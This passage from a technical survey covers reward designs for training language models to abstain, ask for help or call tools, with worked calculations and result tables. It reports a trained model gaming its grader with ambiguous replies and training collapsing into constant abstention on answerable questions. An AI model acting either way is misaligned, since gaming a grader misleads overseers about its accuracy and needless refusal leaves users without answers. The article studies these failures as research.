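| Basis of the labels | Overall accuracy (%) | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) | Abstentions that were justified (%) |
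|---|---|---|---|
| Model and documents | 64.1 | 63.7 | 61.7 |
| Documents only | 58.9 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| Model only | 45.8 | 32.6 | 49.0 |

Before this training, the model never abstained and had an overall accuracy of 46.2%. Training it on labels from its own knowledge alone therefore made it slightly less accurate overall. Four-way labels were a clear improvement, but they lowered the model's accuracy on answerable questions, which had been 70.2%. Nearly four in ten of its new abstentions were on questions it could have answered from its own knowledge or the documents.

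Sun and colleagues found that preference training alone mainly made the rejected replies less likely, without improving the preferred ones, so they added ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies. Without this fine-tuning, overall accuracy fell to 37.1%. Ren and Sutherland describe a related effect, in which running direct preference optimization for too long makes even the preferred replies less likely.

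The four-way labels can still become outdated. Sun and colleagues assigned the test categories using the original Llama-2-7B, but they trained a later version that had already been fine-tuned to handle irrelevant documents. A change to the document collection can also move a question into another category. The last category is the most vulnerable, because Sun and colleagues discourage lucky guesses there by training the model to rank the correct answer below a refusal. If the model later learns the fact, it will already have been trained directly against stating it.

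## Recomputing the labels during training

CRaFT's rehearsal is meant to predict which labels will become outdated. The alternative is to test each question when the model trains on it. This adds almost no computation in some forms of reinforcement learning, because they already sample several replies to every question and check each one. The share of correct replies is a new estimate of the model's success rate at that point in training.

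### How a group of replies becomes a label

Most of the methods in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no target text. For each question, GRPO samples a group of G replies from the current model, gives each reply a reward r, and computes its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the replies earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

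*KARL* samples eight replies from the current model instead of the initial one, and uses the lenient rule that a question is solvable if at least one reply is correct. The result determines which column of rewards applies to the group of replies.

| Reply | Reward if the question is solvable | Reward if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | cannot occur |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

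KARL makes one pass through 19,200 training questions from Natural Questions, so it tests each question only once. Because it runs the test immediately before the update, each label reflects the model at that point in training.

### What the label changes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rewards for every question: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A plain correctness reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The table shows the advantages each reward produces in two invented groups of eight responses.

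| Group | Reply | Correctness reward | Fixed reward (+1, 0, −1) | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 abstentions | Correct | +2.65 | +1.98 | +2.65 |
| | Abstention | −0.38 | +0.54 | −0.38 |
| | Wrong | −0.38 | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| 5 wrong, 3 abstentions | Abstention | 0 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| | Wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

KARL's advantages match those of the correctness reward in the solvable group and those of the fixed reward in the other. This always happens, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend only on which replies get the higher one. KARL's label therefore, in effect, switches between two simpler rewards.

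With the fixed reward, the first group makes abstention more likely even though one answer was correct. Wei and colleagues say that a group with an abstention and at least one correct answer penalizes abstention, but by their formula this is true only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

### Exploration, then calibration

*KARL* divides training into two stages of equal length. In the exploration stage, half of the questions use the correctness reward and the other half use the two-column reward. These rewards differ only on unsolvable questions, so this stage effectively ignores about half of those. The model gets the usual push towards correct answers but only half as much towards abstention as usual. In the calibration stage, every question uses the two-column reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

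The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, as percentages of all test questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Correctness reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 |
| Fixed reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL, exploration throughout | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| KARL, calibration throughout | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

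With both stages, the model gave more correct answers than before training and less than a third as many wrong ones. Supervised replacement training on the same data had reduced the number of correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Initial labels can be misleading. The correctness reward raised accuracy by 17.6 points, so the trained model got right more than a quarter of the test questions that the initial model had not answered correctly. A label based on one attempt before training would have marked all of these as unknown. The test questions were not in the training data, so the model probably already had most of these facts and became better at recalling or stating them. Accuracy on BioASQ's biomedical questions also rose, from 55.8% to 66.0%, without any training on that dataset.

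KARL kept only 4 of those 17.6 points. Compared with the correctness reward, it produced 13.6 points fewer correct answers and 27 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct one does good. Compared with the fixed reward, it produced 7.8 points more correct answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so the fixed reward is better if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

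When the exploration stage used only the correctness reward, the model stopped abstaining. The calibration stage did not bring abstention back because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward. The final model got 55.5% right and 44.5% wrong.

### The threshold hidden in the reward

The rewards in KARL imply a success-rate threshold for abstaining, though KARL doesn't set one explicitly. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p whenever it tries. In a group of G replies, G − 1 attempt an answer and the last can either answer or abstain.

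- If it answers, it earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, which averages 2p − 1.
- If it abstains, it earns +1 only if all the other replies are wrong. This has probability (1 − p)^(G−1), so the average is 2(1 − p)^(G−1) − 1.

Abstaining therefore pays when

(1 − p)^(G−1) > p

For a group of eight, the left side is 0.21 at p = 0.2, so the threshold is just above 0.2. With the fixed reward, an abstention earns 0 and an answer averages 2p − 1, so the threshold is 0.5. The fixed reward gives a wrong answer the same weight as a correct one, while KARL gives it about a quarter of that weight. A model trained with KARL should therefore keep answering questions that it gets wrong three times out of four.

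The threshold also depends on the group size. It is about 0.32 for groups of four and 0.13 for groups of 16, so a developer who changes the group size to save computation also changes how cautious the model becomes. In *KARL*'s tests, the model abstained on 56.8% of the questions with groups of four, 40.6% with groups of eight and 42.2% with groups of 16. The drop from four to eight fits the calculation, but abstention should have dropped again at 16 and instead rose slightly.

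The threshold rises if the other replies sometimes abstain, because they are then less likely to include a correct answer. If each of them abstains with probability a, the condition becomes

(1 − (1 − a)p)^(G−1) > p

For a group of eight, the threshold is 0.31 when the others abstain half the time and 0.63 when they abstain 90% of the time. So the more the model abstains on a question under KARL, the higher its success rate must be for answering to earn a higher average reward than abstaining, which makes abstention self-reinforcing. This calculation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so it is only a rough guide to where training will settle.

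### How training collapses into constant abstention

With a fixed reward, a model can score higher by always abstaining than by replying as it does at the start of training. Llama's initial replies to Natural Questions would earn an average reward of −0.17, while always abstaining earns 0. The model can learn to always abstain without learning which questions it can answer correctly.

To see what causes the change, *KARL* sampled groups of eight responses from two untrained models on two datasets and looked at the groups that affect abstention, which are those with at least one abstention and at least one answer, correct or wrong. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. In such a group, abstentions have a positive advantage whenever they get a higher reward than wrong answers. Making the abstention reward smaller doesn't reduce this advantage, because dividing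 by the standard deviation cancels the change, so a reward of −0.9 would produce the same advantages as a reward of 0.

Once all eight replies to a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and training on that question stops. *KARL* calls this the abstention trap. With the fixed reward and batches of 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention and never recovered. Larger batches avoided complete collapse, though accuracy still dropped early in training. In groups without a correct answer, KARL's two-column reward encourages abstention as strongly as the fixed reward does. The exploration stage protects the model early on by skipping half of those groups.

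Wei and colleagues report no collapse with the same fixed reward when training two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. With documents, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers on the test questions rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Without documents, its correct answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%. Llama's correct and wrong answers were more evenly balanced at the start than in the *KARL* experiment, which may have reduced the advantage of always abstaining.

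The trained Llama also kept answering a very different kind of question, the maths problems in GSM8K. It got 84.6% right and declined only 2.7%, whereas the model from supervised replacement training declined 91.3%. Qwen2.5-7B came closer to always abstaining on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. When given no documents, it declined about 91% of these questions, but it had got 77% of them wrong before training.

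With an abstention reward of r, answering is worthwhile when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds (1 + r)/2, so a higher reward raises the threshold. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on Llama with documents.

| Abstention reward | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
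| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They prefer an abstention reward of 0 because it gives the highest score for correct answers minus wrong ones. That score, like the reward of 0, assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong answer did twice as much harm, the highest abstention reward would be best.

### Old labels inside reinforcement learning

Wei and colleagues also combined reinforcement learning with labels made before training. They sampled 256 replies to each training question from the initial model and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. For unknown questions, the reward was +1 for abstaining and −1 for any other reply. The score in the table is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, averaged over four test sets.

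| Reward | Without labels | With labels made before training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Fixed (+1, 0, −1) | 25.6 | 23.2 |

The labels helped when training used the correctness reward, which otherwise treats abstentions and errors alike, but they slightly lowered the score with the fixed reward. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels became outdated as the model's knowledge changed during training.

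The formula for the advantage supports their explanation. On a question that the model still never gets right, a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, so rewards of +1 and −1 have the same effect as 0 and −1. Adding an "unknown" label to the fixed reward therefore matters only if a correct answer appears. By then the label is out of date, and it does harm by penalizing that answer. The 2.4-point difference is still small enough that it could be chance variation between training runs.

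### Fresh labels for reasoning models

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same solvability test to models that reason before they answer, using 16 replies instead of eight. The model writes out its reasoning, states whether the result is reliable, and then answers or abstains. One reward checks the reliability statement against the draft answer in the reasoning. Another rewards abstention when all 16 final answers fail and penalizes it when at least one succeeds.

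They also calculate that if all K replies in a group fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/K), which is 31% for eight replies, 17% for 16 and 4.6% for 64. A question that KARL treats as unsolvable could therefore have a success rate of almost one in three.

Larger groups of replies gave more accurate labels. On GSM8K, label accuracy was 78.4% with four replies, 84.2% with eight and 89.7% with 16. On MATH, which contains harder problems, it was 72.1%, 79.5% and 85.3%. Huang and colleagues then checked the trained model's abstentions against 64 replies per question. On GSM8K, 82.6% of its abstentions were on questions with no correct answer among the 64, and it abstained on 71.3% of all such questions.

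An ablation on GSM8K isolates the effect of the abstention reward. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B gave 84.6% correct answers and 15.2% wrong ones. Adding the abstention reward cut wrong answers to 9.2%, while correct answers barely changed, at 84.3%. Adding the reliability statement as well gave 85.0% correct and 8.8% wrong.

REIN's rewards favour answering even more strongly than KARL's. REIN gives a correct answer a weight of 8 and the abstention reward a weight of 4. If a wrong answer earns 0 from both, the same calculation as before puts the threshold at about 0.04. This may help explain why the trained models still attempted about nine questions in ten.

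REIN also addresses a problem from the section on training targets, where a model stopped abstaining once its prompt no longer mentioned that option. In the first phase of training, REIN's prompts offer "I don't know" as a possible reply. The second phase removes that offer but keeps the abstention reward, so the model can practise abstaining without the reminder.

### Labels for answers instead of questions

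A group of replies can also provide a separate label for each reply. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* has the model answer and then add "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as abstaining. A second model sorts ten of these answers into clusters by meaning. The confidence reward is 1 for a "sure" answer in a cluster of at least five answers, or for an "unsure" answer in a smaller cluster, and 0 otherwise. Correct answers earn a separate reward.

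Suppose seven of the ten answers name Sydney as Australia's capital and three name Canberra. The confidence reward trains the model to be sure of Sydney and unsure of Canberra, while the accuracy reward makes Canberra more likely. If Canberra becomes the more common answer in later groups, the confidence labels will switch. But if all ten answers name Sydney, the accuracy reward is 0 for each and has no effect, while the confidence reward still trains the model to be sure of the wrong answer.

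After training on ParaRel with the new method, Llama-3-8B answered 61.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, down from 68.4% before training. A GRPO baseline with one uncertainty label per question reached 47.3%, and R-Tuning reached 26.3%. The new method's abstention F1 was 62.0, slightly higher than the GRPO baseline's 60.2. On ParaRel itself, R-Tuning had the better combined reliability score (79.0 compared with 74.3). But the evaluation used labels from the initial model, and the new method had raised accuracy on ParaRel from 48.8% to 59.4%, so some of those labels were probably out of date.

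*CalibraRL* (2026) bases part of the reward on the squared difference between the model's confidence and its correctness, so a confident error is penalized more than a hesitant one. This lets the model learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, whereas *KARL*'s reward would treat all those answers alike.

### Learning when to stop without difficulty labels

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, do not label questions as known or unknown at all. Their method, GracefulRL, ranks success above a safe fallback, such as abstaining, and the fallback above an error. They first show why the obvious reward, with 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error, often fails. With S, F and E as the probabilities of these three outcomes, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes

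S + cF

As one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient of this expression approaches 0. A model that falls back almost every time therefore gets almost no push back towards solving the task. GracefulRL instead maximizes

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training still pushes strongly towards success. Suppose a model has only three possible replies, one for each outcome, and that c = 0.4, F = 0.98 and S = E = 0.01. The gradient on the successful reply's raw score is about 0.006 with the ordinary objective and 0.59 with the logarithmic one, roughly a hundred times as large.

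The new objective also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose the model can't change its success rate p on a question, only the share of the time that it attempts an answer. The ordinary objective makes it always attempt if p > c and never attempt if p < c. Under the logarithmic objective, the best share when p < c is

(1 − c)/(1 − p)

With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the model should still attempt the question 22% of the time. These attempts cause some errors, but they also make it possible to detect when the model has improved. In practice the share can fall below 22%, because a group without any successes does not train the model to succeed.

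Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems at five values of c, each with its own instruction about how cautious to be, and tested it on AIME, a difficult US maths competition. Its error rate was 8.9% with the most cautious instruction and 79.1% when it was told always to attempt an answer. The cautious instruction lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points, so it would be better even if a wrong answer did only a twentieth as much harm as a correct one did good. Much of this benefit comes from the difficulty of the test, since the model got at most 20.9% of the problems right when told always to answer.

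Training with the ordinary objective collapsed in all three test environments. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, a small neural network learned to go there every time if the fallback reward was 0.3 or more. At 0.2 it made some progress and then stalled, and at 0.1 it stopped using the safe square. A smaller Qwen model learned to abstain on every maths problem. In Minesweeper, a language model trained with the ordinary objective took the fallback every time, while one trained with GracefulRL won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained for success alone won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

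They also recalculated the fallback reward during training, setting it to a fraction of the model's current average success rate. This kept the reward below the value of answering an average question, but the maths models eventually stopped abstaining. The larger model's abstention rate fell from about 30% of training attempts to below 0.5%. Updating an average across all questions evidently doesn't replace distinguishing between individual questions.

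GracefulRL can still collapse. In the maze, at c = 0.8, it ended up always falling back with 16 or 32 attempts per maze, and avoided this only with 64. Whichever objective the developer chooses, a success can contribute to the update only if it appears in the group of attempts.

### What the labels still add

GracefulRL checks every reply against a reference answer and counts the successes in each group. The count gives an estimate of the success rate, but GracefulRL doesn't use a cut-off to turn that estimate into a "known" or "unknown" label. Instead, the update divides the credit for success by the count, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

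KARL's results suggest that its fresh labels contribute less than its exploration stage. Without exploration, the labels produced 36.0% correct answers and 14.0% wrong ones on Natural Questions, close to the fixed reward's 34.9% and 11.5%. They made more difference on other data, such as BioASQ, where they gave 52.7% correct and 8.3% wrong, while the fixed reward gave 39.0% and 4.0%. Part of that difference may come from KARL's lower threshold. *KARL* does not include a comparison with a fixed abstention reward of −0.6, which would also put the threshold at 0.2. That comparison would show what the labels add.

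Recomputing labels during training does not always require more sampling than computing them beforehand. KARL generates 19,200 × 8 = 153,600 replies during training, while testing the same questions ten times beforehand would take 192,000. But a developer can reuse the earlier test results in several training runs, while each run with fresh labels needs new replies. The search over three batch sizes would bring KARL's total to 460,800. Long reasoning requires generating far more text. Arora and colleagues' larger model generated 1,024 replies at each of 1,000 steps, with up to 4,096 word fragments per reply, for a maximum of about four billion fragments. KARL limits each reply to 64 fragments, so a full run produces fewer than ten million.

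Recomputing the labels also requires grading all these replies during training. KARL uses a 70-billion-parameter model to grade an 8-billion-parameter one. When the grader alone had to distinguish correct answers, errors and abstentions, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies, which could pass as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. KARL therefore first identifies abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", then sends only the remaining replies to the grader.

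Testing the initial model is still useful for choosing the training questions. KARL's developers sampled ten answers per question from the initial model and used them to build two training sets, an easy one that it got right about 90% of the time and a hard one that it got right about 10% of the time. Training on the hard set gave almost the same results as training on the standard set. After training on the easy set, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong, because almost every group during training contained a correct answer and so gave the model no reason to abstain.

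## From "I don't know" to a request for help

The value of a help request varies between questions because the tool, stronger model or person that receives it may be wrong, slow or expensive. A model's failure on a question is therefore not enough reason to ask for help with it. GracefulRL gives its fallback action one fixed value, which suits abstaining better than asking for help, because an abstention is worth the same on every question.

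### When asking beats answering

Let p be the model's success rate on a question, h the helper's success rate on the same question, and c the cost of asking, measured against a correct answer worth 1. If a wrong answer earns nothing, answering is worth p on average and asking is worth h − c. Asking is therefore better when

h − c > p

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this rule is optimal for two models when the one that uses less compute either answers the question or passes it to the other.

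The rule needs a third option once errors do harm. As before, a wrong answer costs λ, now whether it comes from the model or the helper, and an abstention is worth 0. The other two choices are then worth

answer: p − λ(1 − p)

ask: h − λ(1 − h) − c

Asking is better than answering when h − c/(1 + λ) > p, and better than abstaining when h > (λ + c)/(1 + λ). The table shows how this works for three invented questions with c = 0.2.

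| Question | p | h | No penalty: answer / ask | λ = 1: answer / ask | Best choice when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physicist's field of work | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.7 | −0.8 / 0.6 | Ask |
| The winner of a village chess tournament in 1911 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / −0.1 | −0.8 / −1.0 | Abstain |
| The composer of a minor opera | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 / 0.45 | 0.2 / 0.1 | Answer |

The model does equally badly on the first two questions, so a knowledge test would label both "unknown". But it should ask for help only with the physicist question, because the helper also fails on the chess one. There, the model should abstain if wrong answers are penalized, and might as well guess if they aren't. The opera question counts as known at a threshold of 0.5, and answering is best because the helper is hardly better than the model. If the helper were always right, asking would be worth 0.8, and the model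 should ask even though it usually knows the answer.

Labels for when to ask for help therefore require testing the helper as well as the model. Testing the model alone is enough only in special cases, such as when the helper is equally accurate on every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe situations where the model's low confidence is a poor reason to ask. A specialist helper may be excellent on some subjects and worse than the model on the rest. On other questions both may do no better than chance, for example because the reference answers are unreliable, so asking adds a fee without improving accuracy.

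These labels can also become wrong even if the model doesn't change. If c rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the value of asking about the physicist falls to −0.1, so the right label changes from "ask" to "abstain". *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) points out that systems trained to hand questions to a fixed pool of experts typically need retraining when the experts change or their performance drifts.

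*Pre-Inference Routing for Cost-Efficient Document Field Extraction* (2026) gives an example from reading receipts and similar documents. A small program decides which documents a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, can handle and which should go to a stronger model. When the researchers replaced a stronger model that cost five times as much as Haiku with one that cost three times as much, the program could use the same 13 features of each document, but they had to refit it to the new pair of models, including the threshold for sending a document to the stronger one.

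### Three tools at three prices

The 2025 tool-calling study by Xu and colleagues applies the idea to a calculator, a search engine and a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It aims for a model whose replies follow this order of preference:

correct without a tool > correct with a tool > wrong without a tool > wrong with a tool

Abstaining is not among the options. To measure the trade-off, the researchers use

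utility = accuracy − α × tool rate

where the tool rate is the share of questions on which the model calls the tool, and α is the price of a call. They set α at 0.2 for the calculator, 0.4 for search and 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.0% of questions correctly when it always used the calculator, 95.8% when it always used search and 96.2% when it always used DeepSeek-R1. Subtracting each tool's penalty from its accuracy gives thresholds of about 0.79 for the calculator, 0.56 for search and 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1, and the model should call a tool when p is below that tool's threshold. At p = 0.5, for example, it should call search but not DeepSeek-R1.

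The researchers estimated each question's success rate from repeated samples and trained the models in two ways. With a trained-in threshold, the model learns to answer questions whose success rate is above the threshold and call a tool for those below it. It decides quickly, but must be retrained whenever the price of a tool call changes. With an adjustable threshold, the model learns to give an answer and a confidence score, and the user chooses the score below which it calls the tool. The user can change this threshold when the price changes without retraining the model, but the model must produce an answer and a score before it can call the tool.

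The table compares both with the untrained model's own choices. Each cell gives accuracy, tool rate and utility, except in the last column, which gives the utility of the better fixed policy: always using the tool or never using it.

| Model and task | Untrained | Trained-in threshold | Adjustable threshold | Better fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 90.3 / 75.0 / 75.3 | 96.7 / 45.2 / 87.7 | 93.3 / 33.8 / 86.5 | 79.0 |
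| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 89.5 / 78.0 / 58.3 | 91.1 / 42.3 / 74.2 | 82.9 / 29.7 / 71.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths problems | 73.1 / 50.1 / 43.0 | 93.1 / 55.5 / 59.8 | 79.5 / 35.6 / 58.1 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 95.7 / 83.4 / 79.0 | 97.6 / 37.9 / 90.1 | 97.3 / 28.8 / 91.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 90.4 / 89.6 / 54.6 | 90.7 / 59.1 / 67.1 | 80.3 / 30.3 / 68.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths problems | 77.1 / 24.5 / 62.4 | 93.9 / 29.0 / 76.5 | 90.1 / 21.2 / 77.4 | 74.9 |

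Xu and colleagues report that their approach cuts tool use by nearly 50%, but the reduction is uneven. Averaged over the six rows, the tool rate fell from 67% to 45% with a trained-in threshold and to 30% with an adjustable one. On the maths problems, the trained-in threshold slightly increased tool use and raised accuracy by 17 to 20 points, which suggests that the models called tools on questions where tools helped more. The untrained models had called tools almost as often on questions they usually got right as on those they usually got wrong.

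Training on the model's own success rate, p, worked well here partly because the tools' success rate, h, was close to 1 on every question. The decision to ask for help therefore depended only on p.

### Confidence tokens

A model can also learn to flag doubtful answers so that other software can pass those questions on. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, Self-REF, which adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident".

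1. The small model answers every training question.
2. Each training example contains the question, the model's own answer and a marker, which is "confident" if the answer was right and "unconfident" if it was wrong.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on these examples but exclude the text of the wrong answers from the loss.
4. In use, the model answers and the software computes a score, which is the probability of the "confident" marker divided by the combined probability of both markers. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the question goes to a larger model.

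The exclusion in step 3, which the researchers call gradient masking, keeps the model from learning wrong answers. When an example reads "Music", then "unconfident", the model still reads the wrong answer "Music" but learns only to produce "unconfident" after it. Without the mask, the example would also teach the model to answer "Music". In a test on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, removing the mask made routing less accurate for both models.

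Self-REF thus attaches the doubt to the model's actual mistake, whereas R-Tuning's padding attaches it to the reference answer.

The researchers measured the percentage of questions a small model had to pass to Llama-3-70B for the pair to be about as accurate as the large model alone. The table gives these percentages for Self-REF. For Llama-3-8B, it also gives them for a fine-tuned baseline that uses the probability of the answer as its confidence.

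| Test | Accuracy of Llama-3-70B alone | Llama-3-8B, Self-REF | Llama-3-8B, answer probability | Mistral-7B, Self-REF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.9 | 39 | 90 | 70 |
| OpenbookQA | 78.1 | 49 | 70 | 50 |
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| MedQA | 62.2 | 40 | 80 | 70 |

Part of the saving arises because the researchers fine-tuned the small models for the tests but not the large one. The baseline in the fourth column had the same advantage, so it is the fairer comparison. Self-REF beat it by a wide margin on three of the four tests.

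The comparison also shows that more accurate confidence scores are not necessarily better for routing. On MMLU, the baseline's scores had a lower mean squared error (0.206 versus 0.320 for Self-REF), yet it had to route more than twice as many questions. Routing depends on the order of the scores, so a model can route well even if its scores are too extreme.

Self-REF's labels carried over only partly to new questions. Llama-3-8B had to hand off 39% of MMLU questions after training on MMLU, but 70% after training on OpenbookQA. For Mistral, the share rose from 70% to 75%. Chuang and colleagues call the loss slight, which is fair for Mistral but not for Llama.

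The labels also don't record whether the helper can answer the question. Llama-3-70B, the larger model, gets about 38% of the MedQA questions wrong, and Self-REF doesn't train the small model to hold back questions that both models fail. A label that recorded whether the large model succeeded where the small one failed would avoid some of these wasted calls, but it would apply only to that pair of models.

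### Labels on single steps of a task

An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, may need help at one step but not the next. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels individual steps. Its method, KnowSelf, starts from recordings of correctly completed tasks. At each step, it shows the untrained agent everything so far and asks for the next action.

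- If the agent's action matches the recording, the target is simply that action.
- If the first attempt is wrong but a second attempt is right, the target contains the first attempt, a marker for reflection, the agent's reconsideration and the correct action.
- If both attempts are wrong, the target contains a marker for outside knowledge, a relevant piece of advice from a small collection, and the correct action.

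After training, the agent produces the markers itself. When it writes the knowledge marker, a separate program selects advice and adds it to the prompt.

On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 84.3% of tasks with KnowSelf and used outside knowledge for 15% of its actions. The best method that supplied knowledge at every step completed 77.6%. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, completed 79.9% and used knowledge for 26% of its actions, which fits the idea that a weaker model needs more help. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Llama scored 67.1 while using knowledge for 17% of its actions. A method that always supplied knowledge scored 61.8.

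However, the test at each step compares the agent's action with one recorded action, so it can mark a sensible alternative as a mistake. The agent is also tested only after correct steps, whereas in use it must continue from its own errors. And two failed attempts are enough to assign the knowledge label, with no check that the advice would have led the agent to the right action.

*EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets a model consult stronger models during reinforcement learning and gradually withdraws that option, so that the model answers alone when tested.

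### Asking at a guaranteed loss

All these methods assume that a model can learn when help is worth the penalty for asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take the penalty into account at all. Seven open-weight models received 2,291 four-option questions and could either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. Each prompt stated one of 54 combinations of the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed penalty for consulting the expert (up to 0.2 points) and a penalty for waiting (up to 1.5 points).

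The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, with a prompt that didn't mention the expert, and adjusted it to match the model's accuracy on other questions. Consulting pays when

confidence < expert accuracy − fee − waiting cost

This is the rule h − c > p with a measured confidence in place of p. When the waiting penalty is 1.5 points, a model does better to answer by itself whatever its confidence, because even a correct expert answer leaves it with at most −0.5 points, while its own answer earns at least 0. All seven models still consulted the expert, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

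Every model asked more often when its confidence was lower, but the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often the models asked. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Adding a small penalty of 0.1 points for waiting made four of the models ask more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

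The models could compare numbers, picking the larger of two at least 98.5% of the time in a separate task without trivia. But given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they picked the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always choosing the same action would score 50%. Stating the expected score of each action raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. This fix is hard to apply to real questions, because adding a table of these scores to a question prompt lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in one setting.

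The seven models were fairly small and ran with reasoning mode off, so they had to choose without working through the sum. A wider test covered 46 models, including some from OpenAI's GPT-6 series. At the highest waiting cost, 16 models clearly asked more than half the time, while 18 had rates statistically consistent with 5% or less.

### Training the decision

The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models using three objectives. The simplest trained the model to ask for help whenever the rule favoured it and to give its own answer otherwise. All three objectives used confidence estimates made before training. These probably remained usable, because in most runs the models' accuracy without help changed by no more than a point.

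The decisions were scored by regret, the expected score of the better action minus that of the action the model chose. On new questions with terms like those in training, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. One model, SmolLM3-3B, did worse than before when waiting costs were higher than any it had seen in training.

Fine-tuning also made choices less consistent. An expert who is right 80% of the time, with a 0.1-point penalty for asking, is worth as much as one who is right 90% of the time with a 0.2-point penalty, so a model should treat the two offers alike. The researchers grouped equivalent offers in threes and found that a model's three decisions differed in 5% to 10% of groups before fine-tuning and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

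The increase in inconsistency is less alarming than it looks, because a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. Before training, the models rarely changed their decision as the value of consulting rose past their own confidence, so they had few chances to be inconsistent. Two control models, trained with a fixed waiting cost or with mismatched terms, were inconsistent in fewer than 1% of groups, but they were also poor at switching at the right point. Some of the new inconsistency probably comes from the models starting to respond to the terms, though not yet accurately. A developer would still have to worry that describing the same terms differently could change the decision.

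DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, got cleaner results by training a model to write out the calculation. Their models predicted things like whether a hotel guest would cancel, then chose between acting on the prediction and handing the case to a person. If the person is always right, handing over pays when the model's chance of being correct is below

1 − (cost of handing over / cost of an error)

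If an error is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 75%. Without training, the models' thresholds varied widely and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-mini's threshold was about 53% and GPT-5-nano's was about 91%.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took an accuracy figure from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of handing over. The model then made the right choice in every case except an exact tie, and it did equally well on a held-out dataset. Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. A model can therefore learn to calculate when to ask for help, but it still needs a reliable estimate of its own success rate.

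### Does each question need its own label?

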